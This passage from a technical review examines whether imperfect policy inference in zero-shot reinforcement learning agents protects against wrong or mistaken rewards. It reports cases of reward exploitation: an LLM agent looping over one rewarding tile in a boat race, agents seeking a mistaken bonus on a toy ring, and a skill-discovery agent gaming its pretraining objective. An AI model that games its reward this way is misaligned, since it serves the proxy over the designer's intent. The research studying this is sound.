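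In a boat race, by contrast, errors in optimising the visible reward also lowered the hidden reward. The boat is meant to complete laps, but GPT-5-mini exploited the visible reward by stepping back and forth over one rewarding tile. It earned a visible reward of 9.43 and a hidden reward of 12.66. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more of both, with 24.07 and 48.42.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. The gap between visible and hidden reward widened, even in the larger models. Their explanation is that the models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy and settled on it before they discovered the safe one. Stopping a search too early can therefore cause an agent to exploit a reward, although early stopping might also prevent exploitation.

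### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The closest known case of unplanned robustness comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms.

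The table shows results for one of these algorithms, ATAC, on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah. The task is to move forward quickly, and an expert scores roughly 100. The "medium" datasets come from a middling policy, the "replay" datasets from many different policies, and the "medium-expert" datasets from a middling and an expert policy.

| Dataset | Average score in the data | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
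|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper data, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one. The agents also did far better than the average of the data, so they hadn't merely copied the data. A policy trained to copy it scored 53.3.

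### How pessimism and the data produced it

Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, which means that they assign low values to actions that lead away from the recorded data. This keeps the agent from chasing overestimated values, which it can't check by acting. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem,

$$\max_\pi V_{r}^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^\pi \le 0,$$

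where $r$ is the supplied reward and $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the data never contain action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises the supplied reward only among policies that stay within the data in the long run.

Staying within the data happens to be a good strategy for the hopper. Recording stops when the hopper falls, and Li and colleagues removed the final step of each fall from the data before training on wrong rewards. A policy that falls therefore reaches states the data don't cover, while one that hops steadily can stay within the data indefinitely. In the medium dataset, the longest recordings also have the highest scores.

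The reversed reward penalises the hopper for staying upright, but pessimism can outweigh the penalty. If the worst reward is −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return from staying upright forever is at least −100. ATAC's value estimates can go as low as −200 under the same assumptions, so its estimate for leaving the data can be lower than the worst possible return from staying in it.

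Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. It leads to good behaviour only if the data have a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the supplied reward is also close to optimal for the true reward. Data from an optimal policy meet this condition for any supplied reward, because a policy can stay within such data only by acting optimally. Data from poor policies can also meet it if failed episodes end early and successful ones continue.

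In a small gridworld, the agent was meant to reach a key and avoid lava. In the recorded data, touching lava ended an episode early, while reaching the key allowed it to continue indefinitely. A pessimistic agent reached the key with all three wrong rewards, whereas an agent that copied the data failed.

The protection weakens when the data contain many ways to survive. The hopper's replay data contain behaviour from many policies, and the score on them fell from 101.5 with the true reward to 48.1 with the reversed one. The half-cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so bad behaviour doesn't end them early. Its medium-expert data include recordings with scores from 0 to nearly 100, so a policy can stay within the data and still behave badly. ATAC scored below the average of that data with every wrong reward.

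Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data raise the best score an agent can reach with the true reward, but can make the agent more sensitive to reward errors.

### Limits of the offline results

Some of the hopper's improvement came from removing the falls, not from changing the reward. On the random dataset, removing the falls raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, close to its score with random rewards. On the medium dataset, removing them raised the score only from 84.8 to 88.1, so ATAC still scored slightly higher with the wrong rewards.

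CQL, another offline algorithm, scored 81.4 on the medium walker data with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. But it scored only 2.1 in the same control, which used the true reward and no falls. Li and colleagues suspect that removing the falls made its training unstable, so the low scores with the wrong rewards are weak evidence that it is sensitive to the reward.

Tuning with the true reward also contributed to the robustness. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, choosing the setting that scored best under the true reward. They then reported results from new random seeds. A designer who didn't know the true reward couldn't tune the algorithm this way and might choose too little pessimism.

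Li and colleagues found similar robustness in robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. In a target-reaching task, ATAC succeeded 86% of the time with the true reward and at least 81% of the time with each wrong reward, compared with 59% for copying the data. However, they had changed the environment so that an episode ended and was marked as a success when the arm reached its goal. The original environment has no such marker, and they say that data from it generally lack a positive bias.

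Pessimism can also keep agents away from hazards that the data leave out. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 safety datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the cost limit on nine of them but far exceeded it on the four tasks that involve driving in circles. ATAC's pessimism discouraged hazardous steps because they were missing from the data, whereas the agent in the ring had no reward label for the hazard and walked into it.

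### What a zero-shot agent would inherit

Policy inference would probably not give a zero-shot agent this robustness. Both standard inference formulas are linear in the reward, so flipping the sign of every reward reverses the task vector and makes the agent pursue the opposite task, as it did on the ring. A reward of zero gives a task vector of zero, so all actions have the same estimated value and the agent chooses arbitrarily. With random rewards, sampling noise determines the direction of the task vector, apart from any effect of the average reward, so the agent would pursue a meaningless task as decisively as a real one.

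Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards to distinguish what an agent learns from the reward and what it learns from the data. The test would take little compute for a zero-shot agent, because each new reward needs only a new task vector, not retraining. If an agent still behaved well with reversed rewards, its data or pretraining would probably explain why.

Pretraining could protect against misspecified rewards if it were pessimistic for every task vector. The family of policies would then tend to stay within the data, even if policy inference were exact. Ordinary forward-backward training lacks this safeguard. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen developed a conservative version, but they designed it to cope with poor data, not wrong rewards.

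Pessimism would still need suitable data, which is harder to provide for a zero-shot agent because it must handle many tasks. Data with a positive bias for one task may exclude the behaviour that another task requires. If every long recording shows a robot running forward, a pessimistic agent will keep running forward even when the user correctly asks it to run backward. Li and colleagues warn that this kind of bias can make an agent fail even when the reward is correct. A general-purpose agent therefore needs recordings of many different behaviours, but the more behaviours they include, the fewer the agent avoids by staying within the data.

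The results on network size apply only partly to zero-shot agents. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a small network is trained to find the best policy it can represent under the reward it receives. A zero-shot agent whose policy network is too small has a similar limit. Projection error and noisy labels instead change which reward the agent optimises, and no experiment on network size tests that effect.

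## Measurements of zero-shot agents and human judgments of their behaviour

Benchmark studies measure the performance gap directly on zero-shot agents, but with rewards that are assumed to be correct. The closest evidence on flawed rewards comes from 50 people who compared the movements of a zero-shot simulated humanoid with those of a conventionally trained agent.

### The size of the performance gap

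Touati and colleagues made the first systematic measurement, using thirteen tasks in four simulated environments. In a maze, the agent had to reach 20 different goals, which together counted as one task. A two-legged walker had to stand, walk, run and flip, a cheetah had to walk and run forwards and backwards, and a four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run and jump. They pretrained agents on three replay buffers (sets of logged transitions), each from a different exploration algorithm, and repeated every combination with ten random seeds.

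They also trained TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same buffers with each task's reward, and expressed every zero-shot score as a percentage of TD3's. Forward-backward agents averaged 81% overall and 85% on their best buffer. Successor features built on Laplacian eigenfunctions came second with 74%, and no other method did well consistently. Each environment has equal weight in these averages, so the maze counts as much as all four walker tasks together.

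In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen used only 100,000 transitions from each buffer. A forward-backward agent still reached 80% of TD3's score, although TD3 also had less data.

The humanoid agent, Meta Motivo, lost more. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), it averaged 61% of TD3's score on 45 rewards, and a larger version reached 72%. This comparison is tougher because TD3 trained on each task in the simulator and the researchers kept the best of five runs, so the lower percentages don't mean the gap has grown since 2023.

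| Zero-shot agent | Conventional agent | Zero-shot score as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward, thirteen tasks | TD3 on the same logged data | 81% |
| Successor features with Laplacian eigenfunctions, thirteen tasks | TD3 on the same logged data | 74% |
| Forward-backward, 100,000 transitions | TD3 on the same logged data | 80% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | TD3 with its own practice | 61% |
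| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | TD3 with its own practice | 72% |

In 2026, one-step FB improved on other zero-shot agents by 24%, but that comparison doesn't show how far one-step FB still falls short of a conventional method.

A shortfall of this size needn't come from policy inference. The humanoid study also tested MPPI, a planner that tries sequences of actions in the simulator and scores them with the supplied reward. MPPI uses no task vector or learned features, yet it also averaged 72% of TD3's score.

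All these scores measure how much reward an agent loses when the supplied reward is correct. They don't show whether the agent would exploit a wrong reward less. On the ring of eight states, the agent that ignored a mistaken bonus of 3 had no performance gap under the correct reward, while the agent that couldn't express the correct reward followed even a tiny bonus.

### How Meta Motivo learns from human motion

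Meta Motivo controls a simulated human body by setting 69 numbers, 30 times a second. The body falls over easily, so an agent that explores at random seldom discovers anything useful. Meta Motivo's training therefore included 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing, doing household activities and so on. The recordings contain body positions but no actions or rewards.

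The training method, conditional policy regularisation, pulls each policy towards recordings that resemble its task. It first encodes a recording $\tau$ with $n$ states as the average of the backward map over those states:

$$z_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n B(s_i).$$

A second network, the discriminator, takes a state and a task vector and estimates the probability $D(s,z)$ that the state came from a recording with that vector, as opposed to the agent's own policy $\pi_z$. States that look recorded earn the agent an extra reward of $\log \frac{D}{1-D}$. If $Q(s,a,z)$ is the expected discounted sum of this extra reward, the policy chooses actions to maximise

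$$F(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\, Q(s,a,z).$$

The first term is the ordinary forward-backward value, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards human motion. The discriminator also receives the task vector, so a vector for running pulls the policy towards recordings of running, not just towards human movement in general.

Meta Motivo is designed to give up some inferred reward to stay close to the recordings, so it would have a performance gap even if its policy inference were perfect. A user can't easily override this by supplying larger rewards, because the method allows the task vector to be rescaled to a fixed length, which cancels the change.

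The gap varied widely between kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Share of TD3's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89% |
| Walking and running | 8 | 87% |
| Sitting, lying, crouching and splits | 6 | 71% |
| Moving while crouched | 4 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% |
| Rotating the body | 6 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% |

The researchers say the agent struggles with tasks far from the motion recordings, particularly movements on the ground. So how much reward it loses depends partly on what people did in the recordings, whether or not the reward contains a mistake.

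Meta Motivo reached the target pose 48% of the time, or 66% in the larger version, while TD3 almost always succeeded. TD3 tended to reach a pose faster, but with less natural movement.

### Ratings of the humanoid's behaviour

For the human evaluation, the researchers trained three TD3 agents on each task and kept the one with the best score. They showed 50 people paired videos of that agent and the zero-shot agent, in random order and without labels. The raters judged whether each agent had done the task, which the form described in words or with a picture of the target pose. They also judged which agent moved more like a human, and could answer "both" or "neither".

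On the reward tasks, raters found the zero-shot agent more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4%. Both agents completed the tasks about equally often, although TD3 scored much higher. The paper attributes the difference in naturalness to underspecified rewards, which don't specify much of how the body should move. It adds that, in the worst case, an agent can hack such a reward and earn the maximum with very unnatural behaviour.

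The human judgments of success are more relevant than TD3's score because a task description is closer to what the designer wants than the reward formula. Meta Motivo lost 39% of the supplied reward with little apparent loss of success, so the reward gap exaggerates how much worse it was at the intended tasks. But it was judged only about as successful as TD3, and imperfect inference protects against a misspecified reward only if the zero-shot agent does better. Whether it did depends on how much the designer cares about natural movement.

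Natural movement may be most of what a designer wants from an animated character, but an odd, fast gait might be fine for a robot that has to cross a room quickly. Raters also sometimes found the zero-shot agent human-like on tasks they thought it had failed, so human-likeness can't be used as a substitute for the true reward.

On the target poses, raters preferred the zero-shot agent's movement in 69% of cases and TD3's in 6%, and found them equally good in 20%. The paper's main text reports a higher success rate for TD3 on these tasks, but an appendix reports that the zero-shot agent did better.

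The researchers based their deliberately vague rewards on how a person might describe a task. The reward for running is

$$r(s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_x^2 + v_y^2 > 2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the horizontal velocities of the pelvis. The threshold is a speed of about 1.4 metres per second, so even a brisk walk earns the full reward. Nothing in the formula mentions direction, posture or gait. Meta Motivo ran forward with good form, while TD3 moved in a completely unnatural way.

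In another pair of rewards, one required the humanoid to stand with its right ankle above 0.5 metres and the other above 1.2 metres. Raising the ankle above 1.2 metres satisfies both, but the zero-shot agent raised its foot to a different height for each. The researchers suggest that it finds the simplest policy for each task. They show these behaviours in pictures but report no ratings of them.

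The forward-backward formula may help explain this result. When every reward is 0 or 1, $z_r = \mathbb{E}[rB]$ points in the same direction as the average of $B$ over the rewarded states. The method also encodes a recording by averaging $B$ over its states, so the agent handles a vague reward much like a recording made up of all the states that earn it. If most of those states have the ankle only moderately high, the discriminator would pull the policy towards recordings with a moderately raised foot. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

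An agent could fill in such details without losing any supplied reward. Many gaits earn the maximum under the running reward, for example, so the agent can choose a natural one. This kind of protection doesn't depend on a performance gap, and closing the gap wouldn't necessarily remove it. But if the supplied reward is higher for the wrong gait, the agent has to give up some of that reward to move well.

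### Does imperfect inference explain the ratings?

Only Meta Motivo learned from recordings of people, so the ratings could reflect the regulariser alone. The obvious control is a forward-backward agent without the regulariser. The researchers trained one with the same settings, but it averaged only 10% of TD3's score and reached none of the target poses. It learned roughly how to stand up but couldn't stay standing. The researchers attribute this to poor exploration, since the agent only added random noise to its actions and had no recordings to guide it. They report no human ratings of this agent, which would have been hard to interpret anyway because it had barely learned to control its body.

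METRA, a method for discovering varied skills without rewards, also failed without recordings. Its pretraining objective favours diverse behaviour, and the humanoid satisfied it by lying on the floor in different positions. The objective improved as intended during training, but the agent learned no useful skills. So an agent can exploit its pretraining objective before any user supplies a reward.

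Some evidence suggests that the regulariser matters more than policy inference. ASE, an older zero-shot method without forward-backward maps, also uses motion recordings to shape its policies. On a task that combined walking with holding the arms at medium height, ASE moved naturally but held its arms too high, Meta Motivo held them correctly, and TD3 moved unnaturally. This is only one example, but it shows that an agent can move naturally without Meta Motivo's method of inferring policies.

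That task was one of nine that combined walking with different arm positions. Meta Motivo earned 74% of TD3's score on these nine, compared with 61% on the main tasks, and about 98% of raters found it more natural, compared with 83% on the main tasks. If the performance gap had caused the natural movement, a smaller gap should have made the agent look less natural. The tasks were different, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

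An experiment with a simpler two-legged walker avoids the exploration problem. A forward-backward agent pretrained without the regulariser on varied logged data reached 52% of TD3's score on 42 new tasks. Adding expert demonstrations to its data raised this to 60%. With online training and the regulariser, the agent reached 71%, and a version whose discriminator did not use the task vector reached 77%. In this setting, staying close to the demonstrations did not reduce the supplied reward the agent obtained. However, the demonstrations came from TD3 agents, so the experiment can't show whether the regulariser made the movement more human.

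The walker without the regulariser was competent enough for a human evaluation, but the paper doesn't report one. Having people rate both that agent and TD3 on vague or mistaken rewards would give better evidence about policy inference than the existing ratings do. Varying $\alpha$ on the humanoid would then show how much the regulariser adds.

A zero-shot humanoid model with task vectors of only 32 or 64 numbers failed to learn several of the hardest behaviours, such as cartwheels, backflips and yoga poses. Most scores improved as the vectors grew to 128 or 256 numbers. A model with small task vectors might therefore miss an exploit that required acrobatics, but it would also fail when the user wanted a cartwheel.

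The regulariser doesn't restrict the agent to copying people either. Most policies run with random task vectors did not closely match any recording. The paper also reports unnatural movements, especially when the humanoid falls or stands. A mistaken reward could therefore still select an unnatural policy.

### How greedy policies exploit errors in their own estimates

Overestimated action values can lower the return under both the supplied and the true reward. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen found that forward-backward agents overestimate the value of actions missing from their data. This is a familiar problem in offline reinforcement learning, but a zero-shot agent has it for a whole family of tasks at once.

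Suppose five actions are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high 97% of the time, and a greedy agent then picks an overestimated action. An agent that chose at random would pick one only half the time.

The error then spreads to other states. The agent learns an action's value using the next state in the data and the action its current policy would choose there. If that policy favours an overestimated action, the first action is overestimated too. When errors like those in the example arise at every state and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average overestimate grows to about 93. In a forward-backward model, the same process corrupts the successor measure, so the agent predicts that unfamiliar actions lead to states they don't reach.

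The agent's value estimate is itself a proxy for the return, and a greedy policy optimises it strongly. Imperfect pretraining can therefore cause a Goodhart effect inside the agent even when the supplied reward is correct. In maze experiments, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen found that predicted values rose as the data became smaller or less varied, while actual returns were low.

They demonstrated the problem in a maze where the agent starts in the upper left and has to reach one of two goals. They deleted every action with a leftward component from the data, but the remaining data still contained enough information to solve both tasks. After a million training steps, even the best run of the ordinary forward-backward agent reached neither goal. Such an agent would also fail to reach a goal the designer set by mistake, but this is no advantage if it can't reach the intended goal either.

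Overestimation could be more harmful on a real machine. If the operators who collected the data avoided dangerous actions, the data would lack those actions, and an agent that overestimated their value might try them. In the offline experiments by Li and colleagues, pessimism about missing actions helped agents avoid hazards. Overestimation would tend to lead agents into them.

### Conservative training

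Jeen, Bewley and Cullen adapted a remedy from CQL (conservative Q-learning). Their value-conservative method adds a penalty to the usual forward-backward loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FB}} + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\mu,\,z}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\,z}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top z\big] - \mathcal{H}(\mu)\Big).$$

The first expectation uses actions from a distribution $\mu$ that favours high estimated values, and the second uses the actions in the data, $\mathcal{D}$. Minimising the penalty lowers the estimates for actions that $\mu$ favours and raises them for actions in the data. These effects oppose each other for actions in both groups, so the penalty mainly lowers the estimates for actions missing from the data. The entropy term $\mathcal{H}(\mu)$ keeps $\mu$ from concentrating on a single action. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty,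 and the algorithm adjusts it during training.

This method applies CQL's penalty across many sampled task vectors, rather than to a single reward as CQL does. In the maze without leftward actions, the value-conservative agent reached both goals.

A second version, the measure-conservative method, replaces the final $z$ in each expectation with $B(s')$, where $s'$ is a state from the data. This lowers the agent's estimate of how much time it will spend in each state after taking an action missing from the data. The table gives average scores on two dataset sizes, excluding the lowest and highest quarters of results.

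| Training data | Ordinary forward-backward | Measure-conservative | Value-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 |

With little data, the value-conservative agent scored about 50% higher than the ordinary one and 20% higher than CQL, even though CQL had the task's reward during training. A zero-shot agent can therefore outperform one trained for the reward, at least when data are scarce and the conventional agent has other problems.

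With full datasets, the improvement was only about 5%, because the data are more likely to include the policy's preferred actions. Among these datasets, the one collected by random policies gave the largest gains.

Conservative training was less successful on data from policies aimed at a particular task. On recordings of a walker and a half-cheetah from the D4RL benchmark, the ordinary forward-backward agent reached 10% of CQL's score. The measure-conservative and value-conservative agents scored 5.6 and 6.8 times as high as the ordinary agent, but still lower than CQL. The researchers suspect that narrow data require more careful tuning of the penalty.

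All these tests used correct rewards. If the reward were wrong, closing the performance gap through conservative training could weaken protection against reward errors in situations the data covers, because a more competent agent could exploit them better. It could also strengthen protection against exploits outside the data by keeping the agent away from them.

The two conservative methods may also respond differently to a reward with the wrong sign. Value-conservative training lowers the predicted value of actions missing from the dataset for every task vector it samples, including those for opposite tasks. Measure-conservative training lowers the predicted time spent in future states after those actions. This reduces an action's value only if the rewards in those states are positive, as Jeen, Bewley and Cullen assume they are.

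Suppose a sign error turns a reward of 1 per step into −1, and $\gamma = 0.99$. An action that leads to this reward forever is worth −100. If measure-conservative training halves the predicted future time for an action missing from the data, that action appears to be worth −50. The agent would then prefer the missing action, even though the training was meant to discourage it.

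## Comparisons of better and worse zero-shot methods

We have no direct test of the claim that better zero-shot methods remove any protection against wrong rewards, but we can ask which error each improvement reduces. Some improvements make the agent follow its reward labels more closely. Others give the agent better policies for the inferred reward without changing that reward.

### Changing only the inference step

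BLS, the method from Tu and colleagues, gives the cleanest comparison because it changes only the task vector and keeps the pretrained model's features, successor measure and policies fixed.

BLS starts from the least-squares vector and sorts the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and a set $N$ of all the others. In tasks with a single goal, $G$ contains the states with the maximum reward. In tasks where most states have some reward, it contains the top 5%. BLS then lowers the soft-margin loss

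$$\mathcal{L}_{sm}(z) = \log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\varphi(s)^\top z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\varphi(s)^\top z}.$$

The states in $G$ with the lowest inferred rewards contribute most to the first sum, and the states in $N$ with the highest inferred rewards contribute most to the second. Lowering the loss therefore raises the inferred reward of neglected high-reward states and cuts it for overrated low-reward ones. To keep $z$ near the least-squares solution, BLS adds a trust-region term,

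$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\varphi(s)^\top z - \varphi(s)^\top z_{\text{LS}})^2\big],$$

where $z_{\text{LS}}$ is the least-squares vector. The 500 gradient steps take less than a second and a half.

The soft-margin loss uses the supplied reward only to sort the states, so a mistaken bonus just large enough to put a state in the top set affects the loss as much as an enormous one.

Tu and colleagues chose this loss because optimal policies tend to spend more time in high-reward states, and because rewards that rank states similarly tend to produce similar behaviour. They call the second reason an empirical observation, not a guarantee.

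BLS was tested on OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots navigate mazes and manipulate objects. The table shows average success rates for five kinds of learned features. The agent observes the robot's physical state (proprioceptive observations) in one version of the tasks and only images in the other.

| Features | Least squares, physical state | BLS, physical state | Least squares, images | BLS, images |
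|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |

ICVF and HILP learn features related to the distance between states, and TD-JEPA learns features that predict long-term dynamics. Only the task vector changed, so the pretrained models already contained better policies than the ones least squares selected. With HILP features, BLS matched an agent trained directly to reach goals, which succeeded 37.7% of the time. On this benchmark, better inference can close the performance gap, at least on average.

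BLS also helped when rewards were dense. On a simulated humanoid, it raised the average return from 50% to 65% of an expert's and improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks.

Tu and colleagues then varied the number of HILP features in one maze while keeping the number of reward labels fixed.

| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
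| BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

The model with 500 features still contained good policies, but least squares rarely selected them. Adding features made the agent follow the supplied reward more closely on the ring of eight states, but in a large learned model it can make the agent fail at the task altogether. Such an agent might also fail to exploit a mistaken reward, but it would be useless with a correct one.

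### Better inference on the ring

We can apply the soft-margin loss to the mistaken bonus of 3 at $s=4$ on the ring, which the least-squares agent with three features ignores. (The ring calculations in this section are our own.)

The supplied reward is highest at $s=4$, so $G$ contains only that state. Write the inferred reward as $c + a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$. The constant $c$ cancels out of the loss, and $b$ stays at zero because the problem is symmetric. Without the trust-region term, the loss is

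$$\mathcal{L}_{sm} = a + \log\sum_{s\neq 4} e^{a\cos\theta_s}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $a$ is 1 plus a weighted average of $\cos\theta$ over the other seven states. Those cosines are all at least $-0.71$, so the derivative is always positive and gradient descent keeps lowering $a$. Once $a$ falls from its initial value of 0.25 to below zero, the inferred reward peaks at $s=4$, so the agent goes to the exploit and earns $-1$.

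The same happens with any bonus above 2, because $s=4$ then has the highest supplied reward. Least squares protected the agent from bonuses between 2 and 4, and BLS without a trust region removes this protection completely. It also does so with five features.

BLS doesn't repair the harm that least squares causes, though. With the real penalty of 3 for a hole at $s=0$, the best states are $s=1$ and $s=7$. Three features can't represent two peaks with a dip between them, and the loss is lowest when $a$ is about 2.1, which puts a single peak at $s=0$. The agent walks into the hole and earns $-2$, as it did with least squares. Least squares turned the agent away when the penalty was above 4, but BLS sends it into the hole however large the penalty is, because a larger penalty doesn't change which states are in $G$.

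The trust region can preserve the protection. For dense rewards, Tu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the new task vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the old one, a turn of about 18°. That turn is too small to make $a$ negative when the bonus is 3, so the agent would stay at $s=0$. They found that goal-reaching tasks with sparse rewards needed a much weaker trust region. Any protection may therefore depend on $\lambda$, which researchers tune for performance on correct rewards.

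A simpler rule has a similar bias towards high rewards. The designers of the humanoid agent Meta Motivo weight each label by an exponential of its reward:

$$z_{\text{WR}} \propto \mathbb{E}\big[e^{10\,r(s)}\,r(s)\,B(s)\big].$$

In tests by Tu and colleagues, the humanoid achieved 61% of an expert's return with this rule and 50% with least squares. Starting BLS from the weighted vector raised the figure to 70%.

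On the ring, a reward of 2 has about 22,000 times the weight of a reward of 1, so the three-feature agent switches to the mistaken bonus almost as soon as the bonus exceeds 2. The hole has almost no weight because its reward is negative, and the good states beside it pull the inferred peak to $s=0$, so the agent walks into the hole however deep it is. These results depend on reward scale, since the exponential has a weaker effect when all rewards are smaller. But a rule that emphasises high rewards will tend to make an agent respond to mistaken bonuses and ignore real penalties.

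### One step of improvement

The one-step method in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* improves performance even though its objective is weaker than finding an optimal policy. In ordinary forward-backward training, the policies depend on the forward map, and the forward map must predict the states those policies will visit, so each update changes the target of the next one. One-step training avoids this loop by learning to predict only the states visited by the policy that collected the data.

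The paper compares both methods in a three-state environment where the correct answers are known. After 100,000 training steps, the ordinary method's estimate of the successor measure still had an error of about 0.04. The one-step method's errors fell below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps. Because the two methods are trained toward different targets, this shows that one-step training is more stable, not that it produces better policies.

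The one-step method scored higher on average than ordinary forward-backward agents in eight of ten benchmark domains and lower in the other two. Its average return was 645 on a four-legged robot, compared with 246 for the ordinary agents, but 379 on a two-legged walker, compared with their 400. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 24%, while the discussion of its main results gives a factor of 1.4 over ordinary forward-backward agents. The paper acknowledges that one-step policies may be suboptimal when a task needs several rounds of policy improvement.

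The ring example shows how this limit could affect the agent when the reward is wrong. Suppose the agent has all eight features, so that it infers the supplied reward exactly. Suppose also that the data come from a policy that moves left, moves right or stays with equal probability, and let $\gamma$ be close to 1. The agent moves to whichever reachable state would be most valuable if it then followed the data policy. The table gives these values relative to their average over the ring.

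| | $s=0$ | $s=1, 7$ | $s=2, 6$ | $s=3, 5$ | $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken bonus of 3 at $s=4$ | 2.03 | 1.09 | −0.84 | −1.65 | 0.79 |
| Real penalty of 3 at $s=0$ | −0.79 | 1.65 | 0.84 | −1.09 | −2.03 |

With the mistaken bonus, the one-step agent goes to $s=0$ and earns 1 if it starts at $s=0$, 1, 2, 6 or 7. It ends up on the bonus only if it starts there or next to it, whereas the exact optimiser goes to the bonus from every starting point. With the real penalty, the one-step agent settles beside the hole from any starting point and earns 0.71, the best possible result.

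So a limit on planning can block a distant exploit without hiding a nearby hazard. Projection error in the three-feature agent blocked the exploit but also hid the hazard. But limited planning can also keep an agent in the wrong place. If the one-step agent starts at $s=4$, it stays there for any bonus above about 1.14, whereas the exact optimiser would stay only for a bonus above 2. The one-step agent undervalues the journey to $s=0$ because the data policy would seldom complete it.

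### Searching for a better task vector

Other methods start from the standard task vector and search for one whose policy does better. Harshit Sikchi and colleagues (2025) introduced two such methods, ReLA and LoLA, which collect new episodes with reward labels. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work.

ReLA splits the value of a policy under the supplied reward into two parts:

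$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r + Q_{r-\hat r}^{\pi_z}(s,a).$$

The pretrained model supplies the first part. The last term is the value of the projection error, which ordinary inference discards. ReLA trains a small network to estimate this term from the new episodes and adjusts $z$ to raise the total. This restores whatever part of the reward the features missed, whether it was a bug or a correction.

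LoLA samples task vectors from a distribution. It runs each vector's policy for a fixed number of steps, adds up the supplied rewards and uses the pretrained model to estimate the rest of the return. It then shifts the distribution towards the vectors that scored well.

Both methods can choose only among pretrained policies. This doesn't matter on the ring, because even the three-feature model has a policy for reaching each state. But a search that makes small changes might not find the exploit. If the agent goes to $s=0$, a small change to the task vector sends it to $s=1$ or $s=7$, where the supplied reward is lower, so following the reward doesn't lead the search towards $s=4$. If $s=0$ is a hole, the same small change raises the reward from $-2$ to 0.71, and the search accepts it. The agent has to fall into the hole to learn this, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with an expensive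 robot.

The measured gains from LoLA and ReLA are mixed. Tu and colleagues gave both methods 20 labelled episodes per OGBench task. Across the five kinds of features, LoLA succeeded 27.7% of the time on average, ReLA 20.8%, least squares 28.7% and BLS 35.1%. In simulated locomotion and navigation tasks, Asadulaev and colleagues found that LoLA raised the average return of a forward-backward agent from 592.5 to 616.9, while ReLA lowered it to 585.8. Both comparisons come from papers that propose rival methods, so they may not show LoLA and ReLA at their best.

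The method from Asadulaev and colleagues, ZOL, needs no new episodes. For each candidate $z$, it estimates how much more often the policy $\pi_z$ would visit a recorded state and action than the data do:

$$w_z(s,a) \approx (1-\gamma)\,W_z^\top B(s,a),$$

where $W_z$ is the average of the forward map $F$ over the starting situations. ZOL then estimates the policy's return by weighting the reward labels,

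$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[w_z(s,a)\,(r(s,a)-\bar r)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the data. It improves $z$ by gradient ascent on $J$, with penalties for moving far from the original vector and for visiting a very different mix of states from the data.

This might seem to bring back details of the reward that the features missed, but substituting the first formula into the second gives

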